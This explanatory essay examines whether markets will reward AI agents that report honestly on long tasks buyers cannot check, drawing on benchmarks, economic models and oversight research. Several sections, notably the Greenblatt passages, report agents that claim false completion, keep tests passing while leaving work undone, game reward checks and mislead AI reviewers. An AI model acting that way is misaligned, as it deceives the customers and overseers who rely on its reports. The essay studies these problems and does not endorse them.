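# Will businesses pay for AI agents they can trust with long tasks they cannot check?

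## What it means to buy work that cannot be checked

An AI agent is a software system that works on a task over many steps without a person directing each one. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, an agent consists of an AI model and a "scaffold", which gives the model tools and manages the loop in which the model uses them. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model declares the task done or uses up its allowance of time or computation.

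Businesses give agents work in programming, research and operations. When the agent stops, the customer receives a product, such as a changed code base or a data analysis, and a written report on what the agent did and whether it succeeded. The report is short and the product may be very long, so a busy customer is likely to rely on the report, even though some reports are false. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, wrote that the newest generally available model from the AI company Anthropic is less likely than earlier ones to lie about tasks it has not completed, which implies that the earlier ones sometimes did.

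A "delegated long task" here means work of an hour or more that an agent does on its own and hands back with a report. Businesses that buy such work can spend money on checking it or on agents that report truthfully. They can also settle for something cheaper, such as checking a small sample, a refund clause, an insurance policy or a well-known vendor. Their choice also matters to others, because AI companies have more reason to build honest agents if customers pay for honesty.

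### How long and how hard the tasks are

The usual measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve that gives a model's chance of success for each length of task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For the best models they tested, such as OpenAI's o3, it was around 110 minutes. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

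METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The doubling time is more certain than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

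A model with a 50% time horizon of a week fails about half the time on week-long test tasks, so a customer can't count on it to finish a week-long job. The failures are also unevenly spread across tasks. According to METR, GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The test tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work, with full instructions and success criteria that a computer can score. The November results were much weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

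Data from inside the AI companies point the same way. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but these are the agents' best results. They finish 46% of all delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, by the company's own count in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs models once they are trained. Fortune (2026) added that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once. Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most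 Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

The work tested in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what a business buys. The index has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, most from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The projects had taken the freelancers 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5) and cost an average of $632.60. Each agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three graders then compared its product with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. In October 2025, the graders accepted the best agent's work on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later,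 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for that model, compared with 17.9% for the version before it and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

The steep rise in scores concerns faults that a grader can see. Graders spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each judgment and compared the agent's work with a good human version, which an ordinary customer would not have. Most failures in 2025 were obvious to anyone who opened the files, with 35.7% of the products incomplete and 17.6% including corrupted files. A score of 41.3% therefore means that a client would accept the work at handover in about two cases out of five. The score does not measure how often accepted work contains a fault that nobody would notice in 11 minutes, which matters more as obvious failures become rarer.

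### Goods that buyers can never judge

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge search goods before they pay, for example by measuring a desk. They can judge experience goods, such as restaurant meals, only by using them. Credence goods are goods or services whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them, and car repair is a standard example. The driver knows the car runs again but cannot tell whether the part the mechanic replaced was worn out.

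Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran experiments with human and AI sellers in a simple model of a market for work that buyers cannot check. A buyer has either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and does not know which. The seller can diagnose the problem without error and chooses between two treatments. The cheap one costs the seller 2 and solves only the small problem. The expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who hires no seller gets 1.6.

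Sellers in this market can cheat by doing too little, by doing more than the problem needs, or by charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. An agent may likewise skip the difficult cases, run up a bill for computation the task did not need, or report tests it never ran. If sellers care only about money and no rule restrains them, the theory predicts that they always give the cheap treatment. Buyers foresee this, and competition pushes the price down to 3. At that price a buyer gains 7 half the time and loses 3 the other half, an average gain of 2, which is still better than staying away. Poor quality therefore need not make sales collapse in a credence market. Buyers keep buying at the low price, even though every buyer with a big problem leaves with it unsolved.

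Few delegated long tasks are entirely credence goods. A customer can see whether a program starts but not whether it handles a rare kind of order correctly. How much a customer can check also depends on who the customer is. The same database script may be a credence good to a dental practice but easy for a software company to check.

### Why buyers do not check

Some buyers lack the skill to check an agent's work. A firm that turns to an agent because it employs no database specialist, for example, has nobody who can judge the agent's database work. Mazeika and colleagues used trained workers and subject experts to grade finished projects, and they call the grading "itself a demanding task" that often required learning on the job.

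Other buyers have the skill to check the work but find it too expensive. METR scores its test tasks automatically but still searches the records for "reward hacks", runs in which an agent obtained the score without properly doing the task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. A business with messier work and no automatic score has more to do. The cost of checking is also likely to rise as agents improve. Mazeika and colleagues expect graders to agree less often as AI products become more complex, so they suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

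Nobody can judge the quality of some work until later. The Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs that require "waiting to evaluate", such as trying to raise a website's search ranking. Sales forecasts and much research also belong in this category. Some software faults are similar in practice because they do no harm until an unusual date or a surge of customers triggers them. A late-discovered defect is a fault found only after the buyer has accepted and used the work.

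Each of these obstacles calls for a different purchase. A buyer who lacks the skill to check the work can hire someone who has it. A buyer who finds full review too expensive can check a sample, and the theory of verification costs addresses how large a sample is worth paying for. Neither step does much for a buyer if the evidence needed to judge the work does not yet exist at delivery. That buyer can only choose an agent less likely to go wrong, or arrange for somebody else to bear the loss.

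### What a buyer can purchase instead of certainty

Four things are for sale. The first is an honest agent, one that accurately reports what it did, including what failed and what it left untested. The second is independent verification, which means using evidence other than the agent's word to check whether the work is correct, or whether the agent did it as reported. Anthropic advertises that Claude Fable 5.2 "questions and verifies its own work". This may improve the product, but it counts here as part of the agent's quality because the customer still has only the agent's word for it.

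A buyer can also purchase a promise of compensation. Under a warranty, the seller promises to pay, refund or redo the work if it fails in a stated way, while under an insurance policy a third party takes on the loss. Finally, a buyer can rely on brand trust, which means trusting a seller with work that customers cannot judge because of the reputation it earned on work they could.

Erlei's experiments include close versions of the first three. In one version of the market, the seller must disclose the objective given to its AI model, which is a way of selling honesty. In another, the buyer can see which treatment the seller gave but not whether it was the right one, so this provides only half of verification. A third version makes sellers liable, which forces them to solve the buyer's problem. Commercial warranties are weaker, because they pay out only after the customer discovers a failure.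 The experiments do not test reputation, because each market lasts a single round.

Businesses would show demand for honest agents by paying more for an agent, or choosing it over a rival of similar ability and price, because of evidence that its reports are true. Survey statements that trust is important don't meet this standard. Most purchases of better models don't either, because honesty comes bundled with other improvements. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, offered the improvement in truthfulness that Gangwar described, but also a doubled score on the Remote Labor Index, output up to 30% faster, and a price cut from $10 to $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input. A customer may have switched to it for any of these reasons. Anthropic advertised that the model "keeps itself honest on long runs", but the price cut means it charged no visible premium for the greater honesty.

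Demand for verification is easier to observe. A business shows it by spending money or staff time on evidence independent of the agent, for example from reviewers, outside auditors or separately written tests, or by refusing work that lacks such evidence. When a business checks work only because a law or an insurer requires it, the spending is real but partly reflects the demand of lawmakers or the insurer. Spending on warranties, insurance and the higher prices of famous brands counts as demand for substitutes for verification.

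### A migration of 1,000 files

An example with invented figures shows the buyer's decision. A company has an agent migrate 1,000 files of code from an old system to a new one. The job is realistic. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic credits its models with helping its engineers through "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". The agent returns the files with a report that everything works. An engineer could review all of them for $4,000, or $4 a file. There is a 5% chance that the files contain a hidden fault, perhaps a rounding error in invoices, that will eventually cost the company $50,000.

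The expected loss is 5% of $50,000, or $2,500. Even a review that was certain to catch the fault would save $2,500 on average and cost $4,000, so full review does not pay. It would begin to pay if the chance of a fault rose above 8%, or if the damage exceeded $80,000. (The sum assumes that the company can absorb a loss of $50,000. A small firm that such a loss would ruin has reason to spend more than $2,500 to avoid it.)

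Suppose a second agent halves the risk to 2.5%, either because it makes fewer mistakes or because it reports which files it could not test. The expected loss falls to $1,250, and the company should be willing to pay up to $1,250 more for this agent than the first.

The company will do so only if it can tell the agents apart, and both deliver 1,000 files that appear to work. After 20 migrations, there is a 36% chance that the worse agent has caused no faults, compared with 60% for the better one. To distinguish a fault rate of 5% from one of 2.5% with conventional statistical confidence, the company would need about 900 migrations with each agent. Even that estimate assumes that every fault is discovered. The detection probability is the chance that a buyer ever notices a given fault and traces it to the agent. The lower it is, the more migrations the comparison takes.

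## Theory: the argument that markets will select honest agents

A single company may never learn which of two agents causes fewer hidden faults. A vendor, however, feels the reactions of all its customers together, and several people in the AI industry and in AI safety research expect this pressure to produce honest agents. Their argument has five steps:

1. Buyers lose money from false reports. A company that releases code because an agent wrongly reported that the tests passed has to pay for the repair, and perhaps for lost sales.
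2. Buyers notice the loss and trace it to the agent.
3. They switch to another vendor or buy less.
4. To keep their customers, vendors train their models to report truthfully.
5. That honesty carries over to work nobody checks.

If all this holds, a dental practice that can't check a database script still gets an honest report, because other customers have made honesty profitable.

Few people dispute that false reports usually cost buyers money, but an agent that files customs forms under the wrong codes might get goods across a border quickly, and its user would have no reason to complain until an audit. People disagree mostly about whether buyers notice false reports, and whether agents that are honest on tasks buyers can check will also be honest on tasks they can't.

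### Who has made the argument

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made an early version of this argument in *If your AI model is going to sell* (2023), soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before the release, and in its own tests the model was 40% more likely than its predecessor to give factual answers. Rivals that did less safety work had to withdraw products. Meta, for example, took down Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it confidently made up academic papers. Belfield concluded that safety work was in the companies' own interest.

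These cases support the argument where failures are public. Anyone could ask Galactica for a paper and find that the paper did not exist, and journalists noticed such errors on customers' behalf. Neither journalists nor the public would see a false statement deep in the report on a private software migration.

Aschenbrenner argued in *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023) that society cares so much about safety that a company's ability to align its AGI could decide whether it can deploy the system at all. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, and aligning it means making it do what people intend. Regulators and public opinion can make alignment a condition of deployment even if customers are indifferent, so this pressure could produce honest agents without showing much about what businesses will pay for.

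Other writers on AI safety look for "alignment windfalls", investments that make a system safer and also raise profits within months. They contrast these with "alignment taxes", safety measures that cost money or reduce performance. On this view, companies adopt the windfalls they know about and avoid the taxes, so researchers can do good by finding more windfalls. Truthful reporting looks like a windfall when a customer's main complaint is unreliable work, but like a tax when an agent that reports an unfinished job loses the sale to one that doesn't.

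AI companies now make the argument themselves. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says, "Businesses value trust and reliability." WIRED titled its article on an interview with the company's president *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. There is also some evidence from customers. A Salesforce manager told Kahn that the firm's clients in finance and health care had pushed it toward Anthropic because they considered its model more secure.

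Security here mostly means resistance to misuse and leaks, which is different from reporting truthfully on finished work. Kahn also wrote that Anthropic was winning business customers largely because its models did better at tasks such as coding. Rivals' models cost much less, and Kahn expected customers to become less willing to pay the difference as the performance gap narrowed.

### A formal version

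*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) turns the argument into a mathematical model. Its agents are firms that buy answers from an AI model, check them and resell them to users. A "hallucination" is a false answer, including a false claim to have carried out an action. Users can't see how carefully an agent checks, so an agent can charge for careful checking without doing it.

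In each period the user pays a price p, and the agent pays a fee k to the AI company and chooses a level of checking effort e, which costs it c(e). Without checking, the chance of a hallucination is h0. Effort reduces this chance to

h = h0 · exp(−βe),

where β measures how well checking works. A user who receives a hallucination notices it and leaves for good. Otherwise the relationship continues, and the agent values a dollar of next period's income at δ dollars today, where δ is less than one.

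An agent that skips the checks for one period saves c(e), but raises its chance of losing the customer from h to h0. It keeps checking only if the saving is no larger than the expected loss:

c(e) ≤ δ(h0 − h)V, where V = (p − k − c(e)) / (1 − δ(1 − h)).

V is what the customer's future business is worth to the agent. This effort constraint implies that a trustworthy agent has to earn a profit. If the price only covered costs, V would be zero and the agent would lose nothing by cheating. Competition therefore pushes the price down only as far as

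p = k + c(e)(1 + R), where R = (1 − δ(1 − h)) / (δ(h0 − h)).

R is a markup factor, the agent's profit per dollar spent on checking. The resulting "enforcement price" is the lowest price at which customers can count on effort e.

In the model, if agents care nothing about the future (δ = 0), none of them checks anything, and they compete only on the quality of the AI model they resell, which users know in advance. If agents care enough about the future, the market settles on a single level of effort, which rises with the share of users for whom errors have serious consequences. Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that AI services in fields such as law and medicine will be more heavily checked and more expensive.

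Their numerical example sets δ at 0.95, h0 at 0.20, β at 0.70, the fee at 0.05 and the cost of effort at e²/8. A low-stakes user gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 1.5 from a false one, while a high-stakes user gains 3 or loses 10. With effort e = 1, hallucinations fall from 20% of answers to 9.9%, and the agent's costs are 0.175. The enforcement price is 0.36, about twice the agent's costs. Before paying it, a low-stakes user gains 0.75 per period on average and a high-stakes user gains 1.71. Both gains exceed the price, so both users buy.

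Even in this favorable case, reputation doesn't eliminate errors. Effort stops rising at about 1.97, where the price reaches 0.87 and low-stakes users gain almost nothing from buying. Iyidogan and Ozkes put the hallucination rate at that point below 2%, but their formula gives 5.0%. A rate below 2% would require an effort of at least 3.29.

### When buyers miss failures

The model assumes that the user notices every hallucination. This is reasonable when a wrong answer causes trouble the same day, but much less so for long delegated tasks, whose faults may surface months later or never.

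The assumption is easy to relax. The extension that follows is this text's own and does not come from Iyidogan and Ozkes. Let d be the detection probability. An agent now loses its customer with probability d·h instead of h, and the markup factor becomes

R = (1 − δ(1 − d·h)) / (δ·d·(h0 − h)).

With the same parameters and effort e = 1, the price needed to keep the agent honest rises steeply as detection falls:

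| Detection probability d | Markup factor R | Enforcement price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 53.3 | 6.83 |

When buyers catch one failure in ten, an agent that skips its checks runs a tenth of the risk, so it has to have far more future profit at stake to be deterred. The price of 0.95 is already more than the 0.75 a low-stakes user gains. At one failure in a hundred, the price is four times what even a high-stakes user gains. Low-stakes users stop buying this level of checking when d falls below about 14%, and high-stakes users when it falls below about 5%. (These figures assume that a failure hurts the buyer just as much when nobody traces it to the agent.)

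In practice, buyers would give up on checking sooner, because they have a better alternative than staying away. The example includes a second AI model that hallucinates in 13% of answers and costs 0.30. An agent that resells its answers unchecked charges the same fee and leaves a high-stakes user with a gain of 1.01 per period. In a market of only high-stakes users, this becomes the best contract on offer once d falls below about 7%. These buyers still pay six times the cheaper model's fee for quality they can observe in advance, but nothing for diligence they can't see.

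*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for an online marketplace where AI agents write the product listings. The platform can't tell which listings are false, so it relies on complaints. To deter lying equally everywhere, its penalty per complaint must be inversely proportional to the chance that a misled buyer complains. The paper also assumes that buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less. In its main setting, a misled buyer is about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest rating as about one with the highest. If this assumed ratio is even roughly right, sellers who earn a good reputation then face less of the scrutiny that supported it.

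Detection rates may also fall as agents improve. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power and accumulated knowledge quickly drive down the cost of automating a task, while the cost of having a person verify the result falls more slowly. As the gap widens, businesses face growing pressure to use the work unverified, and hidden risks accumulate.

Defenders of the market argument have two good replies. The first is that most important failures eventually come to light. Software that doesn't work annoys its users, and a bad marketing plan fails to bring in customers, so a firm can learn that something went wrong without any special skill in evaluation. This reply is strong for tasks with a visible result, but weaker where many causes contribute to that result. A firm with disappointing sales may blame the economy, its prices or its own staff before it blames the agent's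 market research.

The other reply is that customers talk. In the model, each dissatisfied user leaves without influencing anyone else. If every noticed failure instead drove away ten customers, a detection probability of 1% would discipline the agent about as well as 10% does in the table. A leading AI vendor has hundreds of thousands of business customers, so even rare discoveries would produce regular bad news. But the news matters only if somebody traces the failure to the agent and is willing to publish it, and companies seldom advertise faults in their own products.

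Market incentives can favor safety when it is clear who caused a harm and who is liable, as in aviation and self-driving cars, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their contrasting example is social media. A long task delegated to an agent may resemble aviation or social media, depending on how well the customer keeps records of what the agent did.

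### From a lost customer to an honest model

Detecting a false report keeps a seller honest only if the seller suffers for it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller who can always cheat once, abandon the damaged name and start again under a new one. The seller weighs the future business its reputation would attract against the immediate gain from cheating plus what it could earn under the new name. If a new identity is cheap and a new reputation is quick to build, fear of losing the old reputation no longer keeps the seller honest.

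A large AI company can't easily abandon its name, so this objection is weak for the best-known vendors. It matters more for small sellers of agents, and most of all for marketplaces where anyone can register an agent without showing who controls it. Gatta and colleagues consider requiring a deposit in such marketplaces, which an agent would forfeit if it cheated. The deposit discourages cheating but also makes honest work more expensive.

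Customers who want to switch vendors also need to know which one to switch to. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) describes a market in which buyers see only a crude label, "authentic" or "fraudulent", and AI can produce attestations good enough to get fraudulent work labelled authentic, so both kinds of work sell at the same price. The economist George Akerlof described this hidden-quality problem, in which sellers of good products can't charge more for them because buyers can't tell which products are good. An honest vendor in such a market has to bear the full cost of its honesty.

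Economists also disagree about whether more competition would help. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which being first brings enormous rewards. As more firms enter, each devotes more to speed and less to safety. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," said Dziuda of the University of Chicago, who helped create the model. The result applies to markets in which customers reward the earliest capable product. If customers could observe honesty and would pay for it, firms would have a reason to compete on honesty too.

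*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) offers a more hopeful model, in which no vendor has to become honest. It assumes only that some weighted average of the vendors' aims is close to the user's own. A user who deals with several differently misaligned models can then do as well as with a single perfectly aligned one. For example, if one vendor's agent exaggerates a project's savings and another's exaggerates its risks, a buyer can learn a good deal by consulting both. But if all vendors train their agents in ways that reward the appearance of success, the agents err in the same direction, and no average of their reports is accurate.

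Vendors that want honest models seem able to get them. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from scientists' real requests to agents, found signs of overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. Overall ability didn't explain the differences. A version of GPT-5.6 overclaimed in 9.7% of assessments and Claude Opus 5 in 32.6%, although their overall scores were almost the same. *K-Bench* also reports that the signal needed to reward honesty in training takes little computation. If so, the wide range suggests that by August 2026 competition had not forced every leading vendor to fix the problem.

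Vendors can also train dishonesty by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when automatic scoring teaches a model to make claims it can't support. It offers a way to predict this before training and a training schedule that avoids it. The experiments used small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics, so the method may not extend to large models doing open-ended work.

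### Does honesty carry over to unchecked work?

Suppose customers punish the false reports they catch, and vendors respond by making their agents more honest. The dental practice benefits only if the agents are also honest in the kinds of work that other customers don't check.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave reasons for doubt in April 2026 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws mainly on Greenblatt's own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks these models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down what was missing. In one case Greenblatt asked an agent to rebuild a program so that it could handle several operations at once. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive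 approach". In another case a script for setting up new computers failed with error messages, but the agent said the job was done.

Greenblatt calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking". The AI tries to appear to have done well, sometimes at the expense of doing well, but it doesn't need a plan to deceive. Greenblatt suspects that the tendency comes mainly from training on tasks that are hard to grade. If graders can't tell an excellent result from one that merely looks excellent, training rewards both.

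The failures were concentrated on difficult tasks that no program could easily check. Greenblatt expects people who closely supervise an agent on ordinary programming to see far fewer. Commercial pressure would produce this pattern if it improved the work customers could judge and only part of that improvement carried over to work they could not. But the evidence is one researcher's experience with long autonomous runs on unusually hard tasks, and some of the failures may have come from a lack of ability.

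How far the problem shrinks depends on how companies solve it. Greenblatt describes four possible routes, with AI research as the example:

- Companies could collect better training data and labels for valuable tasks that are fairly easy to verify. Work that is hard to check might then improve little.
- They could concentrate on easily measured results and make agents so good at achieving these that the rest matters less. This would not help with harder-to-check work at all.
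- They could develop better ways to supervise AI on tasks where human judges mostly agree. Some difficult work would benefit, but not the most confusing questions.
- They could rely on methods that make good behavior generalize from one kind of task to another. This would probably solve most or all of the problem, provided that the AI is not deliberately scheming against its developers.

Only the last of these provides the carry-over that the market argument needs. The others could satisfy most paying customers and still leave the dental practice with reports it can't trust. Greenblatt is mainly concerned with AI safety research, where the hardest questions have few commercial buyers, and thinks commercial incentives "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch". A business that delegates legal strategy or market forecasts is in a better position because vendors want its money, but those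 vendors still get little feedback on whether the work was right.

In the post, Greenblatt was fairly optimistic about visible problems. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behavior would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using agents, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. Both figures are for tasks that are as hard for the newer models as Greenblatt's tasks were for the older ones, as hard to check, and as far from the vendor's main uses. Greenblatt was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work, and thought similar behavior was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work.

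The forecast's year runs until April 2027. Gangwar's report that Claude Fable 5.2 is less likely than earlier models to lie about unfinished tasks fits the optimistic part of the forecast. The pessimistic part could still be right, because unfinished work is among the easier failures to catch.

Customers can also weaken the pressure on vendors by working around the problem. Greenblatt added checklists and had separate AI reviewers inspect the agents' work. Measures tailored to the task resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. The agents' write-ups sometimes misled the reviewers. A customer whose workaround is good enough has less reason to switch vendors, even if it would have preferred an honest agent.

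The best argument that honesty will carry over from work customers check to work they don't is that general honesty may be cheaper to train than honesty only under inspection. A vendor sells much the same model to a dental practice and a software company, and it usually doesn't know which customer will inspect which file. A model that was honest only under inspection would have to recognize when inspection is likely. If it is simpler to train the model to tell the truth everywhere, the software company's checks also protect the dental practice.

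Some experiments support this. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted, in very different situations, to hidden objectives they had instructions to conceal. The paper notes that the models had only weak incentives to hide anything, and that the method works only if a model can put its objective into words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes related work at OpenAI, which trained models to write a separate confession after each answer. Training scored the confession only for honesty, regardless of how well the model had done the task, so admitting a failure carried no penalty. The confessions missed few cases of misbehavior.

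Greenblatt's experience is also somewhat encouraging. When asked directly whether they had completed the full instructions, the agents usually said at once that they hadn't. They had the information customers needed but left it out of their reports. Getting a model to volunteer what it readily admits when asked seems easier than teaching it to recognize its own failures.

Vendors can accidentally train a model to be honest only under inspection if their graders catch false reports on easy tasks but miss them on hard ones. Correcting this takes extra work, and the improvement comes on the tasks where customers are least likely to notice it, so vendors may choose to do nothing. *Split Personality Training* also warns that training a model's ordinary behavior for honesty could make it worse at its tasks, and proposes putting the honest reporter in a separate component that is inactive while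 the model works.

Learning to avoid punishment also does not guarantee general honesty. In simulated markets run by Yang and colleagues, AI merchants that received prompts to reconsider after losing reputation made fewer false claims, while merchants that faced no penalty for lying kept lying.

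## Theory: when a spot check, a warranty or nothing is the better buy

A buyer who can't count on the market to make agents honest has to decide, job by job, how much protection to pay for. A check is worth buying if

p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that the work contains a fault, q is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of the check. The catch rate q describes a single check, so it is not the same as the detection probability.

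In the 1,000-file migration, where p is 5% and L is $50,000, full review costs more than the $2,500 it saves. An automated test that catches only 30% of such faults saves $750 and costs $300, so the company should buy it.

L is usually smaller than the damage, because repairs cost money and sometimes fail. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes both effects in a model of an employee who hands tasks to an AI system. If repairing the migration costs $2,000 and works nine times in ten, L falls to $43,000 and the full review is worth $2,150.

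In the paper's model, a slight difference in skill at spotting errors can switch an employee's best choice from checking the AI's work to accepting all of it. The choice also depends on the employee's personal stakes. In the paper's numerical illustration, success is worth 14 more than failure to the employee and 26 more to the employer, so some employees rationally skip checks that would benefit the employer. A company may therefore get less checking than it wants because the person who would do it has other work.

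### What a spot check can find

Suppose an engineer picks 50 of the 1,000 files at random and reviews them for $200. If ten files are faulty, the check has about a 40% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing all ten is roughly 0.95 to the tenth power, or 60%. If only one file is faulty, the chance of finding it is 5%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty file, the engineer has to review about 260 files if ten are faulty and 950 if only one is.

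Whether a spot check is worth buying depends on how many files contain the fault. Suppose the agent repeated a rounding error in ten files, and finding one leads the engineer to the other nine. The 50-file check is then worth 5% × 40% × $50,000, or about $1,000, and costs $200. The best sample is about 180 files, which costs $720, catches the fault 86% of the time, and leaves the company about $1,440 better off on average than no check. But if the error is in only one file, each file the engineer opens costs $4 and saves $2.50 on average, so no sample size is worth the cost.

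Spot checks therefore suit frequent faults but not rare, costly ones. A fault that exposes customers' bank details might be a hundred times less likely than the rounding error and cost a hundred times as much. The expected loss is still $2,500, and checking a random sample of 50 files removes only $125 of it. An engineer who knows which 50 files handle payments could review those instead. If they contain 60% of the risk, this saves up to $1,500 for the same $200, but a dental practice has nobody who could identify them.

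A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. If there was a 5% chance that ten files were faulty, checking 50 files and finding no faults lowers that chance to 3%. The same check lowers a 5% chance of one faulty file only to 4.8%.

These figures assume that the agent can't tell which files the engineer will open. If the engineer always reviews the files named in the report, or if the agent can read the tests, it can pass by working carefully on only the parts that will be checked. The engineer then learns nothing about the rest from a clean sample, and the risk stays at 5%. Training that rewards passing visible tests can produce this result even if the agent has no plan to deceive. Greenblatt's agent left a program running on its old functions and still passed the existing tests.

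Drawing the sample at random after delivery solves much of this problem. It can also deter careless work, but only if somebody loses money when a check fails. The agent loses nothing, so deterrence depends on the vendor having to give a refund or losing the contract.

### Reviewers that share the agent's mistakes

The cheapest reviewer is often another AI model. Suppose an AI review of the whole migration costs $100 and catches half of all faults, which makes it worth $1,250. A second AI reviewer would catch half of the remaining faults, worth another $625, if its misses were unrelated to the first one's, but would add nothing if it missed exactly the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains that when two reviewers' errors are correlated, the chance that both miss a fault approaches the chance that a single reviewer misses it.

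Common errors are mistakes that several AI models share. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

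In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine AI judges grade other models' answers without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and grade. The link was weaker but still present after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. One Qwen judge gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although their actual accuracy was 41% and 51%, respectively.

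Both studies used exam questions and models that are now old, and choosing the same wrong answer is not quite the same as missing a fault in finished work. But newer studies have found similar results. On questions about Colombian law, models that erred chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt long tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times each. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time.

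Adding a review by a different company's model helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong outside model together found 56.7%. The outside model may simply have been the better reviewer, because using it for both reviews did not do significantly worse than using one of each.

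### Warranties as signals

A buyer who can't check the work can ask for a warranty, which can reveal quality the buyer can't see because the same promise costs a bad seller more than a good one. The economist Sanford Grossman, among others, developed this idea in the 1980s, and *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) applies it to AI-assisted services.

Suppose the sellers of both migration agents promise to pay $50,000 if a fault appears. The seller whose agent has a 5% fault rate expects to pay $2,500 per migration, and the seller whose agent has a 2.5% rate expects to pay $1,250. The better seller can therefore offer the same promise for $1,250 less. The buyer learns from the price which agent is safer, without running the roughly 900 migrations per agent that a statistical comparison would require.

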